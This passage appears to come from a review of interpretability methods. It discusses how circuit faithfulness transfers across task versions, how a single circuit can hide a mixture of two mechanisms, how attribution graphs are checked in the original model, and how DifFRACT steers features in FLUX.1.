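| Arithmetic | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Continuing a repeated sequence | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

The numbers are counts of version pairs, summed across GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. Even a modest change between versions could lower a circuit's faithfulness. In Qwen, a circuit for naming the first object in the list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on that version but 0.27 when the question was about the eighth object.

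The seven pairs where neither circuit transfers are the clearest evidence that the model uses different mechanisms for what a person would call one task. A one-way transfer is harder to interpret, because one mechanism may include the other or the two may partly overlap. But circuits for the sequence task transferred in every case, which agrees with the copying experiments on Pythia.

Edge overlap would have been a poor substitute for this test. The typical overlap (shared edges divided by all edges in either circuit) was 0.45 for pairs where neither circuit transferred, 0.55 where one did, and 0.54 where both did.

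The usual test can also fail to notice that a circuit combines two mechanisms. The researchers mixed arithmetic and entity-binding prompts in equal numbers and searched for a single circuit in Llama:

| Circuit found on | Faithfulness on arithmetic | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Mixture | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The circuit from the mixture works on both tasks, although neither of the separate circuits works on the other task. About 28% of its edges are in both separate circuits, 15% are only in the arithmetic circuit and 55% are only in the entity-binding circuit. Its scores give no sign that it combines two mechanisms. The paper's remedy is to group the prompts by their edge scores and then find a circuit for each group, treating the groups as hypotheses to test.

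Tracing one prompt at a time avoids this kind of mixture, but it gives a result for only that prompt. The low transfer between versions of IOI is a reason to test the result on other prompts before extending it to them.

### Checking attribution graphs in the original model

Attribution graphs need a separate check because they describe a replacement model with frozen attention weights and normalisation factors. In the original model, an ablation can change both. An edge can therefore be exact in the graph and still poorly predict the effect of removing its source. Ameisen and colleagues ablated single features, which did not test whether the pruned graph could produce the behaviour.

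Arora and colleagues tested their neuron circuits more strictly. RelP took its gradients from a replacement model, but the researchers tested the circuits in the original model. They set everything outside the circuit to its mean value and let the rest of the computation respond. Their 200-neuron circuits for verb agreement scored high on faithfulness in this test, so the frozen attention weights did not prevent RelP from finding neurons that mattered. Using neurons also avoids a problem with learned features, which reproduce the model's activations only approximately. In the researchers' comparison, a circuit of features could include the leftover error as a node if it scored highly enough. Such a circuit can be faithful partly because of activity that no feature explains.

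*DifFRACT* used feature graphs to choose which features to strengthen, weaken or reverse while the image generator FLUX.1 produced a picture. Only the feed-forward block containing the chosen feature ran through its transcoder. The other blocks ran as usual, including 41 later ones that the graphs don't cover.

In ten of these experiments, people compared pictures with and without the change, not knowing which was which. Three people labelled each pair in five of the experiments and agreed well. The other five had one labeller each. In one experiment, the change was meant to overcome the model's tendency to give an object its usual colour. With the same number of features changed, those chosen from the graph succeeded more often than the target feature alone and destroyed the object less often than features chosen because they were active at the same time.

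The researchers inspected about 2,000 features and built about 150 graphs, so they could have picked favourable examples. They report keeping a graph if it suggested a testable explanation, whether or not the intervention later worked. The comparison with co-active features is useful evidence that the graph adds information beyond which features are active. But changing a few chosen features only tests whether they influence the picture, and a graph can pass that test even if most of the effect runs through features it left out.
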